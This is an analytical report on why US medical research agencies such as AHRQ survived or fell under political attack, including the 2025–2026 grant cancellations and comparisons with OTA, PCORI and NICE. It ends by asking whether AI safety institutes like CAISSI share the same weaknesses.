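The agency's recovery depended heavily on a new subject, patient safety. In November 1999, a week before Clinton signed the renaming law, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The estimate was disputed but got a great deal of attention, and Congress gave AHRQ $50 million for patient safety research in fiscal 2001. That was roughly three-quarters of the increase in the agency's total budget that year, from about $204 million to about $270 million.

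Patient safety suited an agency that had just escaped abolition. Preventing infections and drug mix-ups is uncontroversial, and studying how to do it rarely threatens a specialty's main source of income. AHRQ's best-known project tested a short list of precautions, such as hand washing and removing unneeded tubes, in about 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The researchers reported in 2006 that the median rate of bloodstream infections from tubes placed in large veins fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of use to zero within three months. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

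The largest single sum came in February 2009, when the stimulus law provided $1.1 billion for research comparing treatments. AHRQ got $300 million of it, about 80 percent of its regular $372 million budget for the year. Critics warned that the research would lead to rationing, and Congress specified in the law that the coordinating council's recommendations were not to be read as rules on coverage or treatment. The money was a one-time grant, and the following year Congress gave most of the continuing work to an independent body, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute.

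### Later attempts to close or merge the agency

The 1999 law authorized the agency's funding only through fiscal 2005. Congress never renewed that authorization but kept appropriating money, so the agency's survival was again a yearly decision. The House proposed ending the agency in the first two bills below. The Trump administration then tried to merge it with another office, and two more House proposals followed.

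| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | A House subcommittee would close AHRQ in fiscal 2013 | The bill never reached the House floor, and AHRQ kept roughly its old budget of $369 million |
| June 2015 | The House committee would provide nothing for fiscal 2016; the Senate committee would provide $236 million | Congress appropriated $334 million, down from $364 million |
| 2017 to 2020 | President Trump's budgets would make AHRQ an institute of NIH, with $256 million to $272 million a year | Congress kept it separate and appropriated $334 million to $338 million a year |
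| July 2023 | House appropriators would provide nothing for fiscal 2024 | Congress appropriated $369 million |
| July 2024 | House appropriators would provide nothing for fiscal 2025 | Congress again provided $369 million |
| May 2025 | President Trump's budget would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, with about $240 million | Congress appropriated $345 million for fiscal 2026 |

The proposals failed for much the same reason as in 1995. The Senate would not go along, and the final figure was usually closer to the Senate's. The biggest cut was about 8 percent, for fiscal 2016. The proposals' sponsors mostly wanted to shrink the government, and they argued that AHRQ duplicated the work of NIH and others, a complaint that NIH's defenders had made about the Center in 1978. None of these attempts began with a dispute over one of the agency's findings.

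### How grantmaking stopped in 2025

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced a reorganization that would put AHRQ into the Office of Strategy, two months before the president's budget proposed the same change. Mass layoffs in early April included the staff who administered grants. According to Public Citizen's *Society of General Internal Medicine v. Kennedy*, AHRQ issued no new awards after the layoffs and stopped reviewing applications. In late July the remaining employees conceded that they could not commit tens of millions of dollars in grant money before it expired on September 30.

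Public Citizen, an advocacy group, describes a lawsuit it brought on behalf of two associations of health researchers. The associations argued that halting the program was an illegal impoundment, or withholding of money Congress had appropriated, and asked the court to order AHRQ to restart its grants. At a hearing the agency agreed to extend the deadline for the expiring money, and the court later moved the deadline to December 31. The researchers then withdrew their request for an immediate order. The extension kept the money from lapsing on September 30, but it did not require AHRQ to award any grants, and the agency no longer had the staff to do so.

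Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004), later examined the fiscal 2025 grants under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The act lets a president withhold appropriated money only in limited circumstances and after sending Congress a "special message". In *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, a decision of October 7, 2026, GAO found that the health department had broken the law by withholding money after the layoffs without sending that message.

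GAO rejected the idea that this was only a "programmatic delay", which happens when a program runs into practical trouble despite honest efforts to spend the money. GAO explained that because Congress had appropriated lump sums, AHRQ officials could choose which research to fund, and instructions in a committee's report did not bind them. But if they did not want to spend the money on one permitted purpose, they had to spend it on another. GAO took no position on whether the research was worth funding and noted that litigation over the grants was still going on.

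### The canceled grants of July 2026

AHRQ made no new grants even though Congress appropriated $345 million for fiscal 2026, much more than the president had requested. Allen, citing the health department, reports that by July about 75 percent of the agency's staff had been fired or had quit since Trump took office. Brent Sandmeyer, a former program officer, told Allen that all the grant managers were gone, so the agency had no way to oversee future grants directly.

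On July 15 AHRQ began telling researchers that it was ending grants already under way. AcademyHealth, the researchers' society, counted at least 67 canceled grants by July 17 and at least 150 by August 20. The cancellations reached 32 states, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026). In the Ars Technica article *“Sabotage”: Experts, Lawmakers Blast RFK Jr. For Destroying Healthcare Research*, Mole (2026) put the combined value of the canceled research grants at more than $250 million. That is probably their full value over several years, and AHRQ had already paid out part of it.

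The letters to researchers were almost identical. They said the grants were no longer in the "best interest of the federal government", according to *Reimagining the Future of Health Research After Sweeping Cuts* (Hanson and Gorenstein, 2026). In the notices that Roll Call saw, the agency said it wanted to "better prioritize agency resources" and listed subjects it now preferred, including patient safety, antibiotic resistance, the overmedication of children, long COVID, artificial intelligence, nutrition and autism.

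Several of the canceled projects were about those subjects. One was a randomized trial in 40 hospitals of ways to use antibiotics more carefully. In another, Eric Roberts of the University of Pennsylvania was studying people enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, who account for about a third of spending in the two programs. His five-year grant began in 2023 but paid for only two years, and he had to lay off a researcher just as the team was about to study changes that Medicare's managers had made.

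The health department replied that it had not terminated the grants. A spokesperson told Roll Call that AHRQ had only declined to award "continuation" funding, and that the law required its director to decide whether each continuation served the government's interest. This defense has some merit, since federal agencies often approve a project for five years but release the money one year at a time, and a new administration may reasonably want different research. But by GAO's reasoning about the 2025 money, a change of priorities could explain replacing a study of Medicaid with one of autism, but not why AHRQ made no new grants on any subject for more than a year.

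### Where did the 2026 money go?

Allen reviewed federal records and found that AHRQ had spent less than $15 million on grants by late July, or about 4 percent of its appropriation. Roll Call had reported 12 days earlier that the agency had spent none of its fiscal 2026 funding. The two reports may have counted different things, since payments made in 2026 can come from money appropriated in an earlier year.

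AHRQ's appropriation also pays for salaries, surveys and contracts, including the evidence reviews that support the Preventive Services Task Force, so neither figure means that $330 million was unspent. Mole writes, more cautiously, that the administration was refusing to spend "tens of millions of dollars".

Some of the money may have gone to other agencies. AcademyHealth reported that in September senators asked about agreements under which AHRQ had moved funds elsewhere in the government. Such transfers can be lawful, and if they paid for work that the appropriation allowed, part of the money was properly spent. If they paid for something else, that is a more serious problem for the health department than slow grantmaking.

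Then, on September 25, five days before the fiscal year ended, the White House sent Congress a special message canceling $810 million across several departments. *Proposed AHRQ Cut Raises Questions About Infection Prevention Research and Support* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that $27.7 million of this came from AHRQ. That was about 8 percent of the agency's appropriation. It is almost certainly the item that Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026) lists as $28 million for health research that the administration called wasteful or duplicative. PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026) reports that most of the canceled money came from programs for refugees and unaccompanied minors.

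The maneuver is called a pocket rescission, and it depends on timing. The 1974 law lets a president ask Congress to cancel money and withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request. If the president asks in March and Congress does nothing, the 45 days end in the spring and the agency must be allowed to spend the money. If the president asks on September 25, the money expires on September 30, well before the 45 days are up, so the agency loses it even if Congress does nothing. In this case the House had already left town until after the November elections.

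Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the White House budget office had "intentionally withheld these funds for months" to make the cancellation possible. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, also called the cancellation illegal. GAO agreed on September 29 in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, its review of the president's message. The White House argued that the law does not expressly forbid the practice. GAO answered that the law requires the money to be made available unless Congress passes a bill canceling it.

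Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan". Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) points out that the opinion will probably have no practical effect unless GAO goes to court, because the administration does not consider itself bound by it. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In 2025 it let the administration cancel about $4 billion in foreign aid by the same method, but said its brief order was not a final ruling on the merits. It also gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs, which has no obvious bearing on grants for hospital research.

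On October 27, nearly a month after the fiscal year ended, AcademyHealth's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026) complained that the public still had no clear account of how much of AHRQ's money had paid for health services research. "These are not state secrets," said Aaron Carroll, who runs AcademyHealth. The society is not neutral, because its members lost grants, but the health department could refute the complaint by publishing the figures.

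The report accompanying the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill contains repeated instructions for AHRQ to brief Congress on how it is carrying out its legal duties. These instructions are not binding, so AcademyHealth wants lawmakers to move them into the bill itself. The government's temporary funding runs out on December 11.

### How this differed from 1981 and 1995

In both earlier fights, each agency's opponents needed Congress to withhold the money, even in 1981, when the president's budget office led the attack. The defenders therefore knew they had to persuade Congress.

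AHRQ's supporters persuaded Congress to fund the agency in 2025 and 2026. Congress provided $369 million and then $345 million, but the agency stopped making new grants. An agency cannot spend its grant money without people to read the applications and sign the awards. By dismissing the people who did this work, the administration was able to stop new grants without the agreement of Congress.

The remedies are also slower. Friendly lawmakers can put money back into a bill within hours, as they did in June 1996. GAO issued its decision on the fiscal 2025 grants more than a year after that money was first due to expire. By then, researchers had lost their staff and patients had left their studies. A court can order officials to commit money, but it cannot easily rebuild a staff with the expertise to choose good research. Even a president who supported AHRQ would now have to hire grant managers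 before making many grants.

The motives were different too. Doctors and device makers had objected to the earlier agencies' findings and advice. The 2025 cuts were part of a much wider reduction in federal staff and research that also hit NIH, which had largely escaped in 1981 and 1995. Carroll and David Atkins, quoted by Mole, say one reason AHRQ was especially exposed is that disparities in care, which Republican leaders once treated as a problem of quality, have become a partisan subject. If they are right, some of the hostility to the agency came from work that Congress had assigned it in 1999.

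### Did giving up guidelines buy safety?

The argument that the retreat made the agency safer is based on its better relations with doctors afterward. No medical society is known to have campaigned to close it after 1996. The AMA became a partner, and AHRQ could sponsor a review of spinal fusion without another revolt. The retreat may also have made the patient safety work possible. That work required hospitals and doctors to cooperate with researchers studying their mistakes, and they would have been less willing to do so if the agency had still been advising against profitable operations.

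But giving up its guidelines did not save AHCPR, because House leaders had made the deal that protected its budget months earlier. The budget's later growth owed at least as much to alarm over medical errors and the 2009 recession as to this concession. An agency that still wrote guidelines might have received some of that money too.

The retreat did not protect the agency from the threats that came after 2012. Neither the House members who tried to abolish AHRQ nor the officials who emptied its grants office were angry about a guideline. Those officials canceled patient safety studies in the same round as everything else, even though patient safety was on their own list of priorities. Allen notes that critics found the cuts strange because the agency's work was so uncontroversial.

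Giving up guidelines may even have weakened the agency's long-term position. The guidelines were its most visible product, and no other federal office made anything quite like them. An agency that funds research grants is easier to describe as a copy of NIH, and opponents repeatedly described it that way. Few patients or family doctors would have noticed when the grants stopped. No one can know whether an AHRQ with well-known guidelines would have had more defenders by 2025, but it would certainly have had more enemies. More defenders might not have helped anyway, since those it had did persuade Congress to keep funding the agency.

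The trade looks reasonable for 1996, when surgeons were the agency's most determined critics and the guidelines were a small part of its budget. It gave the agency about 16 years without a serious attempt to abolish it. But as a result, medical societies, some of whose members earn their living from the treatments in question, took over much of the work of interpreting the evidence for doctors.

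## Why did other bodies under similar attack survive or fall?

Most bodies that judged medical treatments survived if somebody powerful needed their work. That mattered more than how rich their enemies were or how directly they affected payment. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, although few companies opposed it. Britain's NICE has turned down expensive drugs for more than 25 years and still operates. But the cases are few and differ in many ways. A body can also survive in name after an industry or a government has taken control of it.

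### What each explanation predicts

The histories of the Center and AHCPR suggest five explanations, which make different predictions about other bodies.

- If strong enemies are what matters, the bodies that threaten the richest and best-organized groups should fall first.
- If closeness to payment decisions matters most, a body that tells an insurer what to pay for should be in more danger than one that only publishes studies.
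- If the source of money matters most, bodies that need a yearly vote should fall, and bodies with their own income should survive similar attacks.
- If the lack of organized defenders matters most, a body that some influential group needs should survive even a strong attack, and a weak attack should be enough to close one that nobody needs.
- If party conflict matters most, bodies should fall after a change of government, especially if the winners associate them with the losers, and their findings should make little difference.

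### Concentrated losses and scattered benefits

The explanations about enemies and defenders both draw on a theory that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. Suppose a decision by Congress would give *n* people equal shares of *B* dollars, and one of them could raise the chance of that decision by *p* through lobbying. Lobbying is then worth *p* × *B*/*n* to that person, who will do it only if it costs less.

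In an invented example, five implant makers each stand to lose $2 million, and 100 million taxpayers each stand to save $2. A $50,000 lobbyist would improve either side's chances by 10 percentage points, which is worth $200,000 to each maker but only 20 cents to each taxpayer. The taxpayers won't lobby, although together they have 20 times as much at stake.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that a majority whose members each gain only a little can still win when a politician or campaigner takes up its cause, as Waxman did for the Center's renewal. Some beneficiaries can also gain a lot. An insurer that pays for thousands of operations collects the savings from all of them, so it has as much reason to lobby as a manufacturer does.

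This arithmetic leaves out doctors' power as a profession. Blumenthal pointed out that governments have rarely won fights over a profession's autonomy, because they need its members' knowledge to make good policy and their compliance to make it work.

### What the public thinks about doctors and guidelines

The political scientists Eric Patashnik, Alan Gerber and Conor Dowling added public opinion to this account in *Unhealthy Politics* (2017). They argue that Americans trust doctors to protect patients, but that medical societies often defend treatments after studies have cast doubt on them. Politicians who accept the studies' findings risk conflict with the group voters trust most.

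Patashnik described how the project began in an interview, WBUR's *Why We Can't Have Nice Things, Like A More Rational Health Care* (2017). In 2002 a trial found that a common knee operation for arthritis worked no better than a fake one. Societies of orthopedic surgeons reacted with hostility, which surprised the three researchers. In *We know that evidence-based medicine works. So why don’t politicians support it?*, Patashnik told Farrell that the societies also lobbied Medicare to keep paying for the operation, though surgeons eventually performed it less often.

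Patashnik reports the results of a 2009 survey in which 1,026 Americans rated how convincing they found arguments for and against treatment guidelines. Nearly two-thirds were at least somewhat convinced that financial incentives might lead doctors to give unnecessary or wrong care. But more than eight in ten were convinced that guidelines would keep doctors from tailoring care to each patient, and more than seven in ten that insurers or officials would use them to ration care. At most 20 percent found any of the main arguments for guidelines "very" convincing, while 29 to 51 percent said the same of the arguments against.

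A critic on the medical blog KevinMD (2011) read the full questionnaire and objected that it portrayed guidelines as unrealistically rigid. That wording may well have increased the opposition. But opponents in a real campaign would describe guidelines in much the same way, so the survey may be a fair guide to how the public would react.

The researchers also found that telling people doctors supported such reforms overcame much of their resistance. A bipartisan commission's endorsement had so little effect that the team was "stunned", Patashnik told Medical Xpress (2013). *Polarization, the Pandemic, and Public Trust in Health System Actors* describes two later surveys, from 2022 and 2023, which again found that a doctors' group could change opinion. By then about three in ten Republicans said the pandemic had reduced their trust in their own doctors.

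The team also surveyed doctors. Almost 75 percent wanted their medical society to actively critique a study that questioned a common treatment in their field, while 52 percent supported a society that passed on the results without taking a stance. Patashnik concluded that many doctors want their societies to behave like trade associations. That is a little harsh, because some studies deserve criticism and a society's experts are well placed to provide it. Still, it is worrying that so many doctors wanted a critique when the question did not say whether the study was any good.

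These surveys help explain why an ordinary member of Congress avoids this subject. They help less with the votes of 1981 and 1995, which came many years earlier and concerned agencies few voters had heard of. Patashnik's prediction in Batten Magazine, that evidence-based medicine is "virtually certain to fail" if doctors resist it, fits AHCPR's guideline program better than AHCPR itself, because the program ended but the agency survived.

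### AHCPR's cataract team

AHCPR's cataract PORT studied the most common operation in Medicare. According to the team's grant summary on Grantome, surgeons removed more than a million cataracts from Medicare patients each year, and treatment cost $2.5 billion annually. Eye surgeons therefore had a lot to lose from the study. Their organizations attacked it in 1993 but later found it useful.

The team's later findings show why surgeons could find its work useful. Eye tests often showed only mild impairment in patients whose cataracts caused serious trouble in daily life. *Visual functioning, patients should guide cataract surgery* (1998) reports the team's advice that doctors rely more on how well patients function. A surgeon could use it against an insurer who refused to pay because a patient had done too well on an eye chart. AHCPR's February 1993 cataract guideline also resembled the American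 Academy of Ophthalmology's own, GAO testified that year.

This case counts against the idea that strong enemies are enough to bring a body down. It fits the explanation about defenders better, because some of the critics gained a reason to want the research. But an honest research team cannot choose its findings to win over critics.

### The Prospective Payment Assessment Commission

In 1983 Medicare began to pay hospitals a fixed amount for each type of case instead of reimbursing their costs. Congress created a 15-member commission to advise on the new system, including on whether a new technology justified a higher payment. OTA's director appointed the members, which made the commission look independent of the health department. Congressional staff also quietly obtained authority for the commission to support clinical research.

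Blumenthal doubted in 1983 that this design would protect the research, because Congress still had to appropriate the money each year even though it came from Medicare's trust fund. He also expected presidents to distrust a body outside their control and NIH to resent it as a rival.

The commission lasted until 1997, when Congress merged it with the commission on doctors' fees to form the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which still advises Congress. The merged commission is known for its advice on payment, not for clinical trials, so Blumenthal's doubts about the research seem to have been justified.

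The commission's close involvement in payment decisions probably helped it survive. Congress had to revisit hospital payments regularly and wanted advice that did not come from the hospitals or the president. Hospitals could also gain, since the commission might recommend higher payments. The appointment of its members by an outside office is a less likely reason for its survival, because the commission outlived that office.

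### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied technical questions for Congress, from missile defense to medical tests, and had no say in what Medicare paid for. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw OTA, which cost about $22 million a year. Some of its reports had annoyed supporters of particular weapons or policies, but no industry had as strong an interest in closing it as back surgeons had in closing AHCPR.

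In 1995 the House Budget Committee put OTA on the same list of 140 programs as AHCPR, according to Brownlee's article in Washington Monthly. The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and OTA was part of Congress. The House voted to continue some of OTA's work with money from the Library of Congress, but the final bill gave OTA only enough to shut down. It closed that September.

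The comparison between OTA and AHCPR is the most informative, because the same Congress considered closing both in the same year and both depended on yearly appropriations. AHCPR had stronger enemies and was closer to payment decisions, so both factors predict that it would close rather than OTA. Party conflict explains why Congress considered closing both agencies, but not why it closed only OTA.

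The best explanation for why AHCPR survived and OTA did not is that AHCPR was useful to the lawmakers who had to find savings in Medicare. Many committees found OTA's reports useful, but no committee needed them for its main task, and members who valued them could hope to get similar advice from universities or other congressional offices. However, closing OTA also let members show voters that they were making sacrifices themselves, which closing AHCPR would not have done.

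### The Preventive Services Task Force

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer experts, supported by AHRQ, that grades screening tests and other preventive care. In November 2009 it advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties. A Pew survey found that 68 percent of people who had followed the news disagreed. Some Republicans called the advice a sign of coming rationing, and the Obama administration promised that government insurance would keep covering mammograms from age 40.

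Congress kept the task force, which it found useful, but overruled the finding that had upset voters. The 2010 health law told insurers to disregard the task force's 2009 advice on mammograms. The same law greatly increased the task force's power by requiring most insurers to cover any service it graded A or B at no cost to the patient. This new power was popular because it mostly gave patients free care. The task force was also less of a threat to doctors' incomes than the Center had been, because insurers could still pay for services it graded C or D.

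That power made the task force worth controlling. In June 2025 the Supreme Court affirmed the health secretary's authority over it. The department then canceled the task force's July meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November one, and the department postponed another in March 2026 (Reuters, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health*, 2026). In May Secretary Kennedy removed two of the panel's leaders. Reuters identifies them as the chair and vice chair, while *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* (Gleeson, 2026) describes them as the two vice chairs. On September 17 he named eight new members, enough to fill half the seats.

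Kovac (2026), in *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group*, reports that Kennedy had already overhauled the government's vaccine advisory panel and given seats to vaccination skeptics. So he had a general interest in controlling advisory panels, which is enough to explain the changes without a company or medical society behind them. In this case closeness to payment decisions increased the danger, which was a change of membership rather than closure.

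### The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute

Drug and device makers prepared early for the return of federal research comparing treatments. In 2009 the reporter Barry Meier described a new lobbying group, the Partnership to Improve Patient Care. Its backers included the main trade organizations for drug and device makers, and its members included patient groups that received money from medical companies. Its leader, the former Democratic congressman Tony Coelho, said the group did not oppose the research but feared "cookbook medicine" that ignored the needs of individual patients.

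The following year Congress created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a publicly funded private body. Rich and Docteur (*Politics and Policy of Comparative Effectiveness*, 2010) explain that PCORI's supporters remembered AHCPR's budget fight and wanted steadier funding. Congress therefore gave it a trust fund, which draws on Medicare and a charge on private health insurance.

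Congress also limited the threat to industry. Makers of drugs, devices and diagnostic tests have seats on PCORI's board, and Medicare may not base a coverage decision on PCORI's findings alone. The law also restricts PCORI's use of quality-adjusted life years, a measure that weights years of life by the patient's health, so that two years at half of full health count as one. Without such a measure, it is hard to compare the value of a drug that prolongs life with that of one that relieves pain.

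The insurance charge was due to expire in 2019, but Congress renewed it that December for ten years, under a Republican president and Senate. PCORI survived, as the explanation about money predicts. But it also had industry representatives on its board and little power to hurt industry, so nobody can tell how much the trust fund contributed. Still, PCORI's opponents had to wait for a renewal date instead of trying again every year, which is an advantage for any program that takes years to produce results.

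The same 2010 law abolished the Federal Coordinating Council for Comparative Effectiveness Research, which Congress had created a year earlier. The council coordinated research by government agencies and had no power over payment, but critics had denounced it as the beginning of rationing, and what they could make the public believe mattered more than the council's actual powers.

### Britain's NICE

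The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) influences payment more directly than any American body discussed here. Some countries give findings on effectiveness and cost a more explicit role in their health systems than the United States does (Congressional Research Service, 2007), and NICE is the best-known example. When it recommends a drug after a full appraisal, the National Health Service in England must normally start paying for the drug within three months. Drugs that NICE rejects seldom get routine funding.

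For many years NICE generally accepted drugs that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year. Suppose a new drug costs £50,000 more than the usual treatment and gives a patient two extra years at half of full health. Those two years count as one quality-adjusted year, so NICE would normally reject the drug unless the company cut the price.

Such rejections made enemies among drug makers and patients with cancer, and American opponents of comparative research cited NICE as a warning. No government has closed NICE, but British politicians have sometimes given way. From 2011 the government spent about £200 million a year on a special fund for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. In December 2025 it agreed, in a deal with the United States, to raise NICE's usual range to £25,000–£35,000.

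NICE has survived despite having strong enemies, being close to payment decisions and relying on government money, so none of these seems decisive. It helps the NHS avoid spending a limited budget on poor drugs, which would leave less for other patients, and ministers can let it take the blame for refusals. Drug makers also benefit, because a favorable decision obliges the NHS to pay for the drug. HCFA had similar reasons to value the Center but could not make Congress fund it. A British government with a majority usually controls both the health service and the votes in Parliament, so NICE's survival offers only limited lessons for American agencies.

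### How much can these cases decide?

The table puts the comparison cases beside the Center and AHCPR. The entries are judgments, and some could reasonably be different.

| Case | Strong enemies | Close to payment | Needed yearly funding | Organized defenders | Party conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | Closed |
| Cataract team, 1993 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Eventually | Little | Survived |
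| AHCPR, 1995 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some | Yes | Survived with a smaller budget |
| OTA, 1995 | Few | No | Yes | Few | Yes | Closed |
| Payment commission, 1983–1997 | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Merged into a successor |
| Task force, 2009–2010 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some | Yes | Gained power, but Congress overruled it |
| Task force, 2025–2026 | Few | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | New members in half the seats |
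| PCORI, since 2010 | Yes | Limited by law | No | Yes | Yes | Renewed in 2019 |
| NICE, since 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Still open |

Six of the nine cases involved strong enemies, but only one of those six ended in closure. Both closures involved party conflict, but so did four cases where the body survived. Party conflict may therefore make an attack dangerous without deciding the result. The parties have not always been divided over this kind of research. Sorenson, Gusmano and Oliver (2014), in *The politics of comparative effectiveness research*, looked back over forty years and noted that it had generally had support from both parties.

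It is almost impossible to judge whether the source of money affected survival, because only PCORI had an income that did not need a yearly vote. A lack of defenders fits the outcomes best, since the two bodies that closed had hardly any and every body with substantial support stayed open.

That result is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to judge the strength of a body's defenders by whether the body survived. If AHCPR had lost its funding in 1995, historians might now describe Porter and Obey as they describe the insurers who tried to help the Center. A fair test would have someone rate each body's support before learning what happened to it.

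There are also too few cases to separate the factors' effects. Five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only nine rows, two of them about the same task force. The list leaves out bodies that never got through Congress or that closed without anyone writing about them. Defenders in Congress can save a body only if Congress decides its fate, as AHRQ's supporters learned when the administration stopped its grants in 2025.

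### Abolition and capture

Opponents of a public body can stop its unwelcome findings by capturing it instead of closing it. Capture leaves the staff and budget in place but changes whom the findings serve. A manufacturer would usually prefer capture, because a favorable report from a respected public office helps sell a product, and a closed office produces no reports. To prove capture, a critic must show that the findings shifted in favor of an interested party without good scientific reason, and that the party caused the shift.

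Neither the Center nor AHCPR fit that description before it was attacked. About 40 percent of the Center's opinions went against coverage, although industry had seats on its council. Even its one-sided source on transsexual surgery opposed the surgery on ideological grounds and had no product to sell. AHCPR's back-pain panel included six surgeons and still disappointed the surgeons' societies.

The Center and AHCPR were attacked partly because they were independent. Doctors and manufacturers would have had little reason to campaign against an office that approved everything, and NIH's consensus office survived the budget cuts of the early 1980s partly because it offended nobody. But independence does not explain some of what weakened the two bodies, such as the Center's small budgets under Carter or House Republicans' anger over AHCPR's work on Clinton's health plan.

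AHRQ retreated from guidelines but kept publishing findings that some doctors disliked, so the available evidence suggests that it was not captured either. Altering its findings to please surgeons would have done more harm than the retreat did, because readers would have trusted false reports.

Caution can have some of the same effects as capture. Suppose an agency receives ten good research proposals and rejects the three that might cost a medical specialty money. The seven studies it funds could all be accurate, but the specialty would still have escaped scrutiny. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing the rejected proposals with the funded ones. AHRQ's move into patient safety is consistent with such caution, but it is weak evidence on its own because Congress had also provided money for that subject.

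The same problem is easier to see at PCORI, because Congress wrote its limits into law. Rich and Docteur warned that if PCORI spent heavily on research into how clinics and hospitals organize care, it would have less money for resolving disputes over treatments, and doctors might go on using profitable products that work poorly. That could happen even if no one on the board acted improperly.

The task force now faces pressure from officials and possibly from industry. It met on November 19 and 20, 2026, for the first time with its new members. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that, according to some members, health department officials had edited a recommendation on cervical cancer screening and removed references to race and ethnicity. Officials told the members that the changes were only editorial. AHRQ's staff also invited three experts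 who argued for more screening, all of whom had advised drug companies. All 16 members serve under waivers of conflict-of-interest rules, whereas the government used to ask candidates to sell investments that posed a conflict.

An A or B grade would oblige insurers to pay for more tests, so the companies that sell them could profit. But AcademyHealth, which has been very critical of the administration, found that the members asked rigorous questions and pressed the experts on whether screening healthy people improves their health in the long run. The experts acknowledged that the evidence was limited. The evidence of capture would be much stronger if the task force gave those tests high grades without first getting an independent review of the research.

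## Do AI safety institutes share the weaknesses of these agencies?

The American institute shares several of these weaknesses. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. As of December 2026, it has no law establishing it, no permanent director and a budget of about $10 million a year. It also needs AI companies' permission to test their models, whereas the health agencies could mostly work from published studies and insurance records. But lawmakers of both parties want to strengthen CAISSI, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to more than double its budget. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money, though it too began without a law establishing it and with only voluntary access to companies' models.

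### What the institutes do

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In a typical test, a company gives the staff early access to a model it plans to release. The staff might ask the model to find and exploit a flaw in software, and compare its success with that of older models and human experts. They might also ask for help with a biological weapon, a request the model is supposed to refuse. They send the results to the company, which decides whether to fix anything before the release.

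Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The Biden administration put the American one, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. In August 2024, NIST announced the institute's first testing agreements, with two leading developers.

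According to NIST, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the office as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It took its present name in the fall of 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The latest change therefore probably had little to do with the office's own work.

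Lutnick's change mattered more because it came with new duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Its staff focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models for hidden weaknesses. They must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISSI therefore examines the products of the same companies it defends abroad. Congress never asked the National Center for Health Care Technology to represent manufacturers in this way.

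### An office without its own law

No law establishes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its duties without asking Congress. A later secretary could probably close it the same way.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the office a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the office needed. He also withdrew an amendment to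 lift a cap on how many technical experts the office could hire.

The $100 million authorization would only have set a maximum. If Congress funded CAISSI at the same share of its authorized amount as the Center, about 11 percent, the office would get about $11 million a year, roughly what it has now.

Obernolte has also drafted a much broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would establish the office in law and, as Roll Call notes, override many state AI laws. A fight over those state laws could endanger CAISSI's legal basis, much as the dispute over doctors' fees nearly prevented AHCPR's creation in 1989. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

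### Money and staff

For fiscal 2026, congressional negotiators set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of it for CAISSI, in a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The statement therefore allows NIST to give CAISSI less than $10 million. The Center received an average of $2.6 million a year, and consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the two offices' budgets have been almost the same in real terms.

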